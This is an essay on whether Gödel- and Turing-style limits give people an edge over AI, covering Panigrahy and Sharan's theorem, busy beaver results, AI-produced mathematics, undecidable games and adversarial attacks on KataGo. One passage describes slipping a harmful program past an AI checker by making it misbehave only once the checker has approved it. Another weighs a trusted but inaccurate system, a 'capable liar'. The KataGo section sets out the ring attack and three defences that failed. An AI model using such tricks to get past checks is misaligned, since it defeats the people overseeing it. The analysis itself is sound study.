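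- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct answer to a question, the system has some chance of answering it too. A single question that a person can easily and provably answer, and that the system never can, is enough to disqualify it.

According to the theorem, a system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once, so one that is accurate and trusted is not human-level.

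The third definition is very demanding. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an analogy to chess, arguing that a supposedly human-level system would be missing some part of human reasoning if it struggled with positions that most players could solve easily. The definition is reasonable for testing whether a system can do everything people can do. It is a bad measure of strength, since a program can misjudge a few odd positions and still beat every human opponent.

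### Gödel_program, line by line

The proof uses a program called Gödel_program, built for a particular AI system A. This system's task is to judge whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they stop on every input.

The basic version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Gödel_program runs A on Gödel_program's own text, then loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops if A outputs anything else. This is close to the program in the halting proof, except that A may abstain. Answering "well-behaved" would make the program loop, and answering "not well-behaved" would make it stop, so both answers would be false. An accurate A can therefore only output "don't know", and Gödel_program then stops.

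If A might run forever, a program that calls A might wait forever, so the full version never runs A. It takes as input the text of a program P and a trace T, which is a step-by-step record of a computation. The lines below summarize the full version.

1. Check whether T is a valid record of A running on P. If it is not, stop.
2. Check whether the record ends with A outputting "well-behaved" about P. If it does not, output 0 and stop.
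3. Check whether P accepts a program and a trace as its input. If it does not, stop.
4. Run P on the pair consisting of P and T, and output the result with the word "Not" in front of it.

The first three lines only inspect finite texts, so they always finish. The fourth runs P, which could run forever, but Gödel_program reaches that line only when A has judged P to be well-behaved. If A is accurate, P stops on every input, so line 4 finishes too and Gödel_program is well-behaved.

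Suppose A judged Gödel_program to be well-behaved, and let T be the record of that run. If Gödel_program is given its own text and T as inputs, the checks all succeed, so line 4 runs Gödel_program on those same inputs, which leads to line 4 again, and so on without end. (Any output would have to be the same as itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.) Gödel_program would then not be well-behaved, and A's claim would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this verdict, not even occasionally by random choice, since one such run would supply the record T.

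Panigrahy and Sharan state this second half for any A, without assuming accuracy. That looks like a slip, although the theorem still holds. An inaccurate A can output "well-behaved", and Gödel_program will then run forever on the input just described.

So far, the argument has proved only that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved. A system that can reason about programs could prove this too. A person who trusts A already assumes that A is accurate, so she can conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. She relies on her trust in A where Lucas wanted to rely on his opponent's word, and the argument has the same form as "if F is consistent, then G".

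She can judge Gödel_program correctly because it depends on what A outputs and not on what she says. She has looked no further into the program than A has. Someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever she predicts, and she would have to abstain or be wrong. A second AI system, set up to assume that A is accurate, could also give the correct verdict on Gödel_program. If she is wrong to trust A, her short proof has a false premise, and she may confidently declare that a program always stops when it doesn't.

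### From halting to planning, search and harm

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to tasks that sound much closer to practical power, such as planning. In a planning problem, the task is to find a series of moves from a starting state to a goal, or to prove that none exists. They turn the run of a program into a planning problem in which each step of the computation is a move and the goal is a state where the program has stopped. For every accurate, trusted system that makes no random choices, there is a planning problem of this kind on which it outputs "don't know", although a short proof shows that the goal cannot be reached. If the system always finishes, it also outputs "don't know" on some problem where a plan exists and a person can prove it.

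"Planning" has a limited sense here. A program without random choices has only one next step at any moment, so the planner in these problems never has to choose between moves. The plan that the person finds and the system misses is to let the program run.

The result about search is more interesting because it does not need infinite time or memory. The task is to tell whether following a network's links can lead from one point to another. For a network of size T, an accurate and trusted system that runs for slightly less than T steps must output "don't know", while a person has a proof that no route exists, and the proof's length is fixed however large T is. The underlying program runs the system on the question of whether the program itself will fail to stop within T steps. If the system answers that it will fail, the program stops at once, so that answer would be false if given before the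 deadline. The system can give it correctly once the deadline has passed, but by then it has taken about as long as a search of the whole network, which is hopeless for a large enough network.

The argument also extends to harm. Call a program harmless if it never enters any state on a list of harmful states fixed in advance. One can write a program that runs A to check whether the program itself is harmless, enters a harmful state if A outputs that it is, and otherwise avoids harmful states. An accurate A will not certify this program, so the program is harmless, and a person who trusts A can prove it. The construction assumes that A always finishes and enters no harmful state while it runs. It works for every property that Rice's theorem covers.

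Allowing answers that are only probably right does not remove this limit. Panigrahy and Sharan call a randomised system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" on a positive fraction of its runs, that fraction is within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts (with the same condition for "does not halt"). They build a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times and estimates how often the output is "halts". If this is more than half the time, the program almost certainly loops. If it is less than half, the program almost certainly stops. If it is exactly half, the estimate probably never finishes, so the program probably never stops. Any positive fraction is therefore far from the true probability, so a calibrated system that always finishes can never output "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

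### What the person gains

In a precise sense, then, a person can know something that a machine cannot output. To find it, she needs the machine's code, or at least a way to run the machine from inside another program. This gives her one question whose answer that machine cannot output. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and write that "the system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances".

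She may not keep her advantage for long, either. A programmer can add a rule to A that outputs "well-behaved" when the input is the text of A's Gödel_program. The amended system, A′, gives the correct verdict, because the old program still inspects records of A, not of A′, and behaves as it did before. Panigrahy and Sharan reply, as Lucas did about adding Gödel sentences to formal systems, that A′ has a Gödel_program of its own, so the same problem recurs.

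The reply is correct, and it is enough for a theorem about what no system can do, but it is weaker as a prediction of who wins. Writing the new Gödel_program and adding the new rule are both mechanical, so each time the person gets ahead, the programmer can bring the machine level with her. I. J. Good similarly argued that if Lucas could prove that he can always make the next improvement, somebody could use the proof to design a machine that always makes it. Lucas answered that a person can learn the method without being able to write it down as a program. Even if he is right, the person has to keep up with every new version of the machine, and each time she gains only the answer to a question that nobody had asked.

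The theorem's two conditions also seem unlikely to hold in a conflict. Accuracy means never making a false claim, and present AI systems often make them. Trust means that people assume the system never makes one, which is a strange assumption about an opponent. The theorem permits a system that is human-level and trusted but not accurate, such as a very capable liar whom everybody believes. Of the three combinations the theorem permits, this is probably the one that should worry people most.

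A person could try to use her advantage over A by putting something valuable behind a lock that opens only for a correct and definite verdict on A's Gödel_program. A could not give that verdict itself while it remained accurate and unamended, but it could pay somebody to type the answer. The lock would also open for A′, for any other program that assumed A to be accurate, and for a program that simply guessed "well-behaved".

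Panigrahy and Sharan offer a reason, which they mark as speculative, to take such cases more seriously. Their constructions need a program that calls the AI system judging it, and they suggest that with general-purpose systems such calls "may not be implausible". I think they are right, because plenty of software already sends questions to a language model, and developers may well ask the same model to check that software. But the program must also do the opposite of what the model predicts, and ordinary software has no reason to do that.

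Someone who wanted to get a harmful program past an AI checker could write one that misbehaves only if the checker has passed it. A cautious checker would abstain, and its owner could refuse to run anything it had not passed, although this would also exclude some harmless programs. Self-reference therefore has a real use in a conflict, but it is available to anyone trying to get past the checker, and an AI system could write such a program as easily as a person could.

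## Does acting successfully require proof?

A person can sometimes know the answer to a question that a particular machine cannot answer. This would give people power over machines only if success at other tasks depended on such answers, but most ways of achieving a goal involve no proof. Generals attack without a proof that they will win. Banks protect payments with encryption that nobody has proved unbreakable, and chess programs beat every human player although nobody has solved chess.

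The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Gödel's Theorem*, a page of his online notebooks, that the theorem concerns deduction from axioms, which is useful and important but far from our only source of knowledge. Scientists do not use such deduction very often. They learn mostly by observation and experiment, and a machine that takes in data can do that too.

### Choosing without a proof

Proving that a plan works means deriving its success from assumptions, with no exceptions. Seeking the best expected result is less demanding. For each plan, an agent estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's value, and adds up the products. It then picks the plan with the highest total.

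Suppose a delivery firm has an AI agent plan its routes every morning. A rule of thumb takes seconds and produces routes that cost £10,000 a day in fuel and wages. A scheduling program usually finds routes that cost £8,000, but it sometimes searches for hours, and nobody, including the agent, can prove that it always halts.

The firm's records show that 388 of the last 400 runs finished within ten minutes. The agent therefore runs the program with a ten-minute limit, at a cost of £20 in computing, and falls back on the rule of thumb if no schedule has appeared by then. It estimates the chance of success at 388/400, or 97%, so the expected cost of a day's deliveries is

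0.97 × £8,000 + 0.03 × £10,000 + £20 = £8,080.

This is £1,920 less than the cost of using the rule of thumb alone. An agent that refused to run any program without a proof that it halts would pay £10,000 every day.

The estimate of 97% could be badly wrong without changing the decision. Trying the program is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%, because success is worth £2,000 and trying costs £20. The agent can also prove that no day will cost more than £10,020, since anybody can find out whether a program stops within ten minutes by running it for that long. The agent has replaced a question it may be unable to settle with an easier one that is good enough for planning deliveries.

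The fallback matters a great deal here. Starting a war has no fallback, so a 3% chance of disaster might be far too high. An agent deciding whether to start one would be right to want much stronger evidence, although people who make such decisions don't get proofs either. The estimate also assumes that tomorrow's deliveries will resemble past ones. A rival who could choose the firm's orders might pick some that make the program run forever, but the cost could not exceed £10,020.

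Finding the very best plan may be undecidable, since a plan can include running any program, but the agent only has to compare the plans it has thought of, using rough estimates. It will sometimes miss a better plan, as will its human opponents, and it only needs to choose better than they do.

### Turing on infallible machines

Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). In a 1948 report quoted by Copeland, he wrote that Gödel's theorem and related results show that a machine for judging mathematical statements must sometimes fail to answer *if* it is not allowed an occasional wrong result.

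The halting theorem rules out a checker that correctly tells, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A checker that always answers but is sometimes wrong is easy to write. It can run each program for an hour and guess "runs forever" if the program hasn't stopped by then. Turing's construction still yields a program that this checker misjudges, and the checker also misjudges every program that takes two hours to stop.

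A machine can similarly accept a Gödel sentence without proving it. If standard set theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but set theory can prove neither that sentence nor its own consistency. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that it is consistent. A machine that accepts the Gödel sentence on this evidence could be wrong, as could the mathematicians who accept it for the same reason.

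Panigrahy and Sharan's result about calibrated systems shows that tolerating error doesn't remove every failure. But in a contest, a failure on one question matters only if something valuable depends on that question.

### Halting in practice

Termination provers are programs that try to prove that other programs always stop. They typically look for a quantity that gets smaller on each pass through a loop and cannot fall below zero. For example, if a loop removes one parcel from a list on each pass, the number of parcels left is such a quantity, so the loop must end. For more complicated loops, the prover tries combinations of the program's variables. If it finds no suitable quantity, it stops without an answer.

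By Turing's theorem, any program that proves other programs always stop will miss some that do. It can still succeed often on the programs people write, because programmers usually intend their loops to finish and have a reason to expect that they will. The tools that can handle Windows device-driver routines benefit from this. Even some very short programs are exceptions. One starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the result is 1. Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number.

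The busy beaver game, invented by Tibor Radó in 1962, is a harder test because its programs serve no purpose that would require them to stop. It covers all Turing machines with n states, which are roughly the rows in a machine's table of rules, each started on a blank tape. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that eventually stops. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would settle the halting problem for these machines, since an n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop.

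Researchers have nevertheless found that BB(5) is 47,176,870. They released a paper with the proof in September 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). According to Feedbagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*, they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a proof-checking program confirmed the result. No single method can determine whether every machine of every size halts, but a collection of methods settled every five-state machine.

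Six-state machines are much harder to settle. BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 unsettled ones on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Whether one machine, called Antihydra, ever halts depends on a mathematical problem that looks very difficult. Hard halting questions therefore arise even for tiny programs, although the list of unsettled machines keeps shrinking. AI systems have helped with much of the recent work on it.

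### How far away are the unprovable sentences?

Gödel sentences are artificial, but logicians have also found more natural statements that particular systems cannot prove. One is Goodstein's theorem, which concerns a simple process. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the results are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, they are 26, 41, 60 and keep growing for a very long time.

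Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the process reaches zero from every starting number. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general statement, although ordinary set theory can. Peano arithmetic can prove the result for any *particular* starting number, at least in principle. From 4, the number of steps has about 121 million digits, so no physical process will ever depend on reaching the end.

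The Paris–Harrington theorem of 1977 is similar. If every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured red or blue, and N is large enough, some group of, say, five numbers will have pairs that are all the same colour. Paris and Leo Harrington added the condition that the group must have at least as many members as its smallest number. The general statement, which also covers triples, larger sets and more colours, remains true with this condition, but Peano arithmetic can no longer prove it.

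The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove or disprove it either. This does not affect what computers do, because adding the hypothesis or its negation to the axioms yields no new theorems about whole numbers, and therefore none about whether a particular program halts.

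Busy beaver enthusiasts have come closer to ordinary programs. They build a machine that goes through all proofs in set theory and stops if it finds one that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but set theory cannot prove that it does. The first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle, from 2016, had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a record of 432 states from August 2025 and four more records within eleven days in October 2026, the last with 215 states. Two of the record-setters used ChatGPT to find their machines, and Claude helped to write the formal checks for the last three. The smallest such machine has at least six states, and Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20.

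A table of rules for 215 states fits in about half a kilobyte, so even a very short program can do something that set theory cannot settle. But the 215-state program's only use is to look for contradictions in set theory, and anyone could sensibly bet that it will never stop.

Some sentences closer to practical life may also be unprovable, though nobody has recognised them as such. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* also describes a 4,888-state machine that stops only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians expect that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, and perhaps it can't be proved in set theory. If so, people who rely on set theory can't prove it either.

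### Self-reference as a by-product

The theorems depend on self-reference, and some writers have thought that intelligence does too. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* left him and many other readers with the idea that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. Penrose drew the opposite conclusion about machines, but he also made self-reference central to whether AI could succeed.

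Aaronson argues that the AI systems of 2026 count against both. He thinks they outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, yet nobody had to build in anything about self-reference. The models learned to talk about themselves and about Gödel's theorem from the same training that taught them about plate tectonics. He sets aside two partial exceptions: the instructions that tell a model its role, and the use of each piece of generated text as input for the next. A commenter on the post pointed out that developers also use models to supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited kind of self-reference.

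The halting theorem still applies to the models, and Aaronson accepts that self-reference might have something to do with consciousness. He argues against the idea that machines must overcome some Gödelian obstacle before they can do difficult intellectual work. If that were so, one would expect them to struggle in mathematics, where proof matters most.

### AI in mathematics

Current AI systems are not struggling with mathematical proof. They have produced new results even on open problems, where, unlike on exam questions, there is no guarantee that a proof exists.

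The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, which a website now collects. According to Quanta Magazine, a contributor named van Doorn started working on some of them in October 2025 because he thought he was still better at mathematics than AI and did not know how long that would last.

Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + δ, for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and signed a paper about it.

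Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on open problems. They came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In a blog post that month, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but he found no figure for how many attempts had failed.

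OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so most attempts apparently produced nothing the company thought worth publishing. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the results.

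OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many of the results have Lean versions, but mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they care about. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that a senior mathematician found one manuscript so unclear that he would have rejected it from a journal.

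It is too early to count all 372 groups as solved problems. But the known failures are ordinary ones, such as a wrong sign or a badly written argument, and no report attributes any of them to Gödel's theorem. The successes don't require an infallible machine. In a letter from around 1940, quoted by Copeland, Turing wrote that we find proofs by "hitting on one and then checking up to see that it is right". A model can guess badly most of the time and still produce new theorems, if someone or something can check its guesses.

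### Good networks that no algorithm can find

The best counterexample to all this is an engineering result. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove that for some problems a good neural network exists but no algorithm can produce it. Neural networks are the mathematical functions behind most modern AI, and training adjusts them to fit data.

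The problems resemble those in medical imaging. An MRI scanner takes fewer measurements than an image has points, so many images fit the measurements. A standard method picks one that is simple in a certain mathematical sense. The question is whether an algorithm can train a network to do this when it can read its training data to any number of decimal places, but never exactly.

Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, states the result in terms of correct digits. Choose any whole number K of at least 3, and any number L of training samples. There is then a class of well-behaved problems with these properties:

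- Networks accurate to K digits exist, but no algorithm can produce one for every problem in the class. Making random choices does not raise its guaranteed chance of success above one half.
- An algorithm can achieve K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
- An algorithm can achieve K − 2 digits with only L samples.

As a simplified example, suppose a firm must send a tonne of goods by the cheaper of two routes, but knows the prices only to a certain number of decimal places. If the prices agree in all those places, the firm can't tell which route is cheaper. Further decimals may agree as well, so no fixed number of them is always enough. The firm could send all the goods by the wrong route, yet lose almost nothing. Colbrook makes the general point in his slides that a solution with nearly the best score may be far from the best solution.

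A score close to the best is enough for a firm that cares about costs, but a doctor may need the correct image, because a small change in it can hide a tumour.

The preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* reports training two types of network on 8,000 samples. The target was an error of at most 0.001, but the networks' errors stayed at about 0.003 and 0.0026, even with more precise data. The preprint also shows that the theorem holds even for algorithms that can solve the halting problem. The halting problem is therefore not the obstacle, although the University of Cambridge, in its publicity, traced the obstacle to a paradox discovered by Gödel and Turing.

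The result does limit what engineers can promise, because no general training method can guarantee arbitrary accuracy on every problem of this sort. Colbrook told the university that this is a problem in areas where people need a guarantee. How much it matters depends on K, a property of the class of problems that engineers cannot choose. Where K is 10, an algorithm can still reach eight digits from a limited number of samples, which is plenty for most purposes. Where K is 3, it can guarantee only one digit from those samples, or two with unlimited data, and that may be too few to be useful. The result gives people no advantage, though, because a person who works out the image by any step-by-step method from the same imprecise data faces the same limit.

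Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, also prove that the barrier disappears under certain conditions, which many MRI problems meet. Their algorithm then produces accurate and stable networks. They tested these networks against small disturbances designed to do as much damage as possible. Such disturbances completely deformed the images from an older network, AUTOMAP, while the errors in the new networks' images stayed about as small as the disturbances.

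## Could an unsolvable game stop a machine from outplaying people?

A delivery firm can plan its routes well without proofs, but a strategist also faces opponents who are making their own choices. Several theorems extend limits like Gödel's to games, describing some in which a winning strategy or a best reply exists but no program can compute it. These limits would help people only if people could play such games better than machines can.

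### A winning strategy that no program can follow

The mathematician Michael Rabin published the first of these theorems in 1957. Suppes (1958) explains the construction in a short review. The construction uses a program g that turns each whole number into a whole number, and G is the set of all its outputs. The game has three moves.

1. The first player names a number i.
2. The second player, knowing i, names a number j.
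3. The first player, knowing both, names a number k. If g(k) = i + j, the first player wins. Otherwise the second player wins.

The second player is therefore sure to win if i + j is outside G. Rabin chose g so that infinitely many numbers are outside G, but no program can list infinitely many of them without also listing some number in G. Some number outside G is always at least as large as i, so the second player always has a winning move. If a program could find that move for every i, then running it for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adding i to each answer, would list infinitely many numbers outside G and none in it, which Rabin's choice of g rules out. So no program can win every game as the second player.

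Rabin also showed that if the second player sticks to one computable strategy, the first player can learn to beat it after finitely many games. The first player tries each i in turn, writes down each sum i + j, and meanwhile lists the outputs of g until one of them matches a sum. There must eventually be a match, since otherwise the sums would again form the impossible list. The first player can then win every later game by repeating the numbers that produced the match. This procedure is mechanical, so a program could use it to beat a person who follows a fixed rule.

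A program can still play the second side fairly well. In 1944, the logician Emil Post built a set of the kind Rabin needed that contains at most half of the numbers up to any limit. If G is Post's set, a program that picks j at random from a large enough range will win at least about half its games. A small change to Post's method makes the set sparser and raises the win rate to 99%. The odds may be much worse for other sets, but Rabin's theorem rules out only a program that never loses.

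### A computer made of playing cards

Rabin invented his game to prove a theorem, but *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows that a game people already played contains an undecidable problem. *Magic* is a trading card game in which players build decks from more than 20,000 cards. The paper sets up a game between two players, Alice and Bob, in which the cards carry out the steps of a Turing machine.

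A collection of creatures serves as the machine's tape. Each creature's type, such as Elf or Demon, stands for a symbol. Its toughness, the amount of damage that kills it, shows how far it is from the place the machine is reading. The creature at that place has toughness 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on.

A step of the computation begins when the cards on the table force Alice to play a card that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the creature being read. Another card has a rule such as "whenever an Elf dies, create a white Demon", so a new creature replaces the dead one and a new symbol replaces the old. The new creature's colour determines whether the machine moves left or right. Other cards then adjust the toughness of the creatures on each side to match the new position.

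Alice wins if the machine halts; otherwise the game repeats its forced moves forever, which is a draw under the rules. Anyone who could always tell which will happen could solve the halting problem. A 60-card deck legal in a tournament format can set this up on the first turn, given the right opening cards.

Once the machine is running, however, neither player has any decisions left to make, so skill makes no difference, as in the planning problems that Panigrahy and Sharan built from programs. A person watching has no general method for predicting the result either. A player who can set up the machine already has unlimited resources and every card in the deck, so she could surely find an easier way to win.

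A follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), gives the players some choice again. Their choices over several rounds supply numbers for an equation, and the machine then searches for a solution. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes a claim similar to the original paper's, but about a newer card game. These are worst-case results about positions that someone has to build on purpose, and a program can play an ordinary game of *Magic* without reaching one.

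### Replies that no program can compute

Economists have found a limit that applies to more familiar situations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves, as trading partners and allies do.

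Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in many repeated games, including this one, a program can play a strategy to which no program can play the best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, describe the technique behind such results. A simplified version follows.

1. Number all programs. In round n, the opponent treats your move as the answer to a question about program n: if it runs on the input n and stops, will it output 0 or something else? Cooperating means "0" and defecting means "something else".
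2. The opponent doesn't know the answer yet. In every round, it runs the earlier programs for a little longer.
3. If one of them stops and your answer about it was wrong, the opponent punishes you by defecting. If a program never stops, either answer is safe.

If the two answers otherwise earn you the same, the best reply is to be right about every program that stops. No program can do that because, as in the halting proof, someone could write another program that does the opposite of whatever the first one predicts.

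But a player that has the opponent's program can compute a near-best reply when later rounds count for less. Suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before. Everything after round 44 then makes up less than 1% of the total. The player can try all of its own possible sequences of 44 moves, about 18 trillion, and choose the best. Whatever it does afterwards, its score will fall short of the best reply's by less than 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

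Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out a weakness in this kind of guarantee. A strategy can be close to the best when judged from the start and still do terribly in the distant future, because the distant future hardly counted at the start. The player can fix this by making a new plan every round, and looking 66 rounds ahead each time is enough to keep the loss below 1% from any point onwards. Trying every sequence of 66 moves would take far too long, so the player would need a cleverer search, but that difficulty makes the problem intractable rather than undecidable.

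The limit is more serious for very patient players. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang studied players who care only about their long-run average score. They found a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma that a fast program can play and that has a best reply, but every computable reply scores, on average, at least one point per round less than the best one. They proved similar results for players who discount the future less and less.

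They also found that this problem disappears in Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who works out the opponent's next move can win the round whatever that move is, so the opponent has no way to reward or punish earlier play. Fortnow and Whang proved that one program can do as well as possible in the long run against every opponent whose strategy is a fast program. Dargaj and Simonsen show more generally that, for long-run averages, the problem arises only if a player can sometimes earn more than the opponent could limit him to.

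Best replies that no program can compute are therefore a bigger concern in alliances and trade than in a simple guessing game. But they arise only if the opponent adopts a very odd policy, such as ending an alliance over a wrong answer about a computer program. A person who follows any step-by-step method will also miss the best reply, and nobody has shown that people have another method that finds it.

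Nachbar also discusses the economist Ken Binmore's warning that the idea of a perfectly rational player may run into problems like those Gödel and Turing found. Suppose a method could examine the opponent's method and always choose the best reply to its move. If both players used it in Matching Pennies, both would have to win, which is impossible. But a player can break even on average against anyone by tossing a coin, and a machine can do this as well as a person can.

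### Chess and Go are still unsolved

To win a contest, a player has to do better than the opponent, who usually can't find perfect moves either. Machines have overtaken people in games that are too complicated to solve, which shows that winning doesn't require perfect play.

Unsolved games have not stopped machines from outplaying people. Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best human players now have no realistic chance against leading programs. Go is more complicated, with roughly 10 to the power of 172 possible positions, and researchers are still working out the results of perfect play one board size at a time. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) uses two proofs for most boards. If perfect play gives Black a lead of v points, one proof shows that Black can win when White gets a head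 start of v − ½ points, and the other shows that White can win with a head start of v + ½. No such proof exists for the full 19-by-19 board.

Go programs surpassed the best human players without solving the game. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo while still early in its own training, and later became much stronger. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022.

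Chess and Go are finite, so a program with enough time could solve them, which might make them the wrong test. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) deals with a version of Go on boards of any size, where a compressed record gives the earlier moves. It places perfect play among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an exponentially growing amount of memory. The problem is therefore decidable, whereas Rabin's game is not. During a game, however, a player who would need longer than the age of the universe to find the best move is no better off than one who could never find it. Both have to rely on judgement, and machines now have better judgement than people in chess and Go. People would have an advantage in undecidable games only if they had some special ability in them, and there is no evidence that they do.

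### Penrose's blocked chess positions

Penrose thinks he has found signs of such an ability in chess. He told Fink that people consistently do better than computers in certain positions because they see the game more abstractly, which makes a proof of a draw clear. In these positions, Black has far more material than White, but a wall of pawns shuts most of it in. White can draw by moving the king back and forth and leaving the wall alone. A good human player soon notices that nothing can ever break through.

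Chess programs traditionally look ahead through many moves and score the resulting positions, partly by counting the pieces. In these positions the count heavily favours Black, and looking further ahead shows only more moving of pieces back and forth. In the early 2020s, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still took a very long time to recognise these draws. If it was playing Black with little time to think, it could even give up a bishop to avoid the draw and end up losing.

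These are real failures in a contest, but they don't come from Gödel's theorem. With the pawns locked, only a few pieces can move, so a program could check every position they can reach, or a programmer could add a test for such walls. Programmers have had little reason to do so, because the positions almost never occur in ordinary games. Stockfish also found the draws when it had enough time, so they aren't beyond the reach of every program.

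### How an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program

Go provides much stronger evidence that people can beat a superior machine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won all 1,048 test games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It also won over 97% of games when KataGo looked ahead far enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

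The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and usually lost the game as a result.

People can learn the strategy. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

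This weakness comes from the rules of thumb KataGo learned for judging whether a group is safe. KataGo trained mostly by playing against itself, and the rules work very well in the positions that such games produce but fail for rings. A beginner can learn to defend a ring after a short explanation, and an ordinary program can count the empty points around it. The attacker is itself a program, so understanding rings cannot require a non-mechanical mind.

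Finding the weakness required extensive access to KataGo. Wang and colleagues could not read its internal settings, but they could give its network any position and see its response. They also trained against a fixed copy, which could not adapt. An enemy's military planning system would probably be harder to obtain, although someone might steal it or its makers might publish it. Once the strategy was known, Pelrine needed no special access to use it.

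### Attempts to repair KataGo

This simple mistake has been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

KataGo's developers had tried the first defence themselves. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games from positions that contained rings. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. They also found a new trick that did not involve rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones as if it could take one back, although the rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal.

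The second defence was an arms race in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of its games when KataGo had a moderate amount of search. Even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, the last attacker from the arms race won 42% of the time.

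For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to attacks with rings. They therefore suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness, because a program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never have its mistakes exposed.

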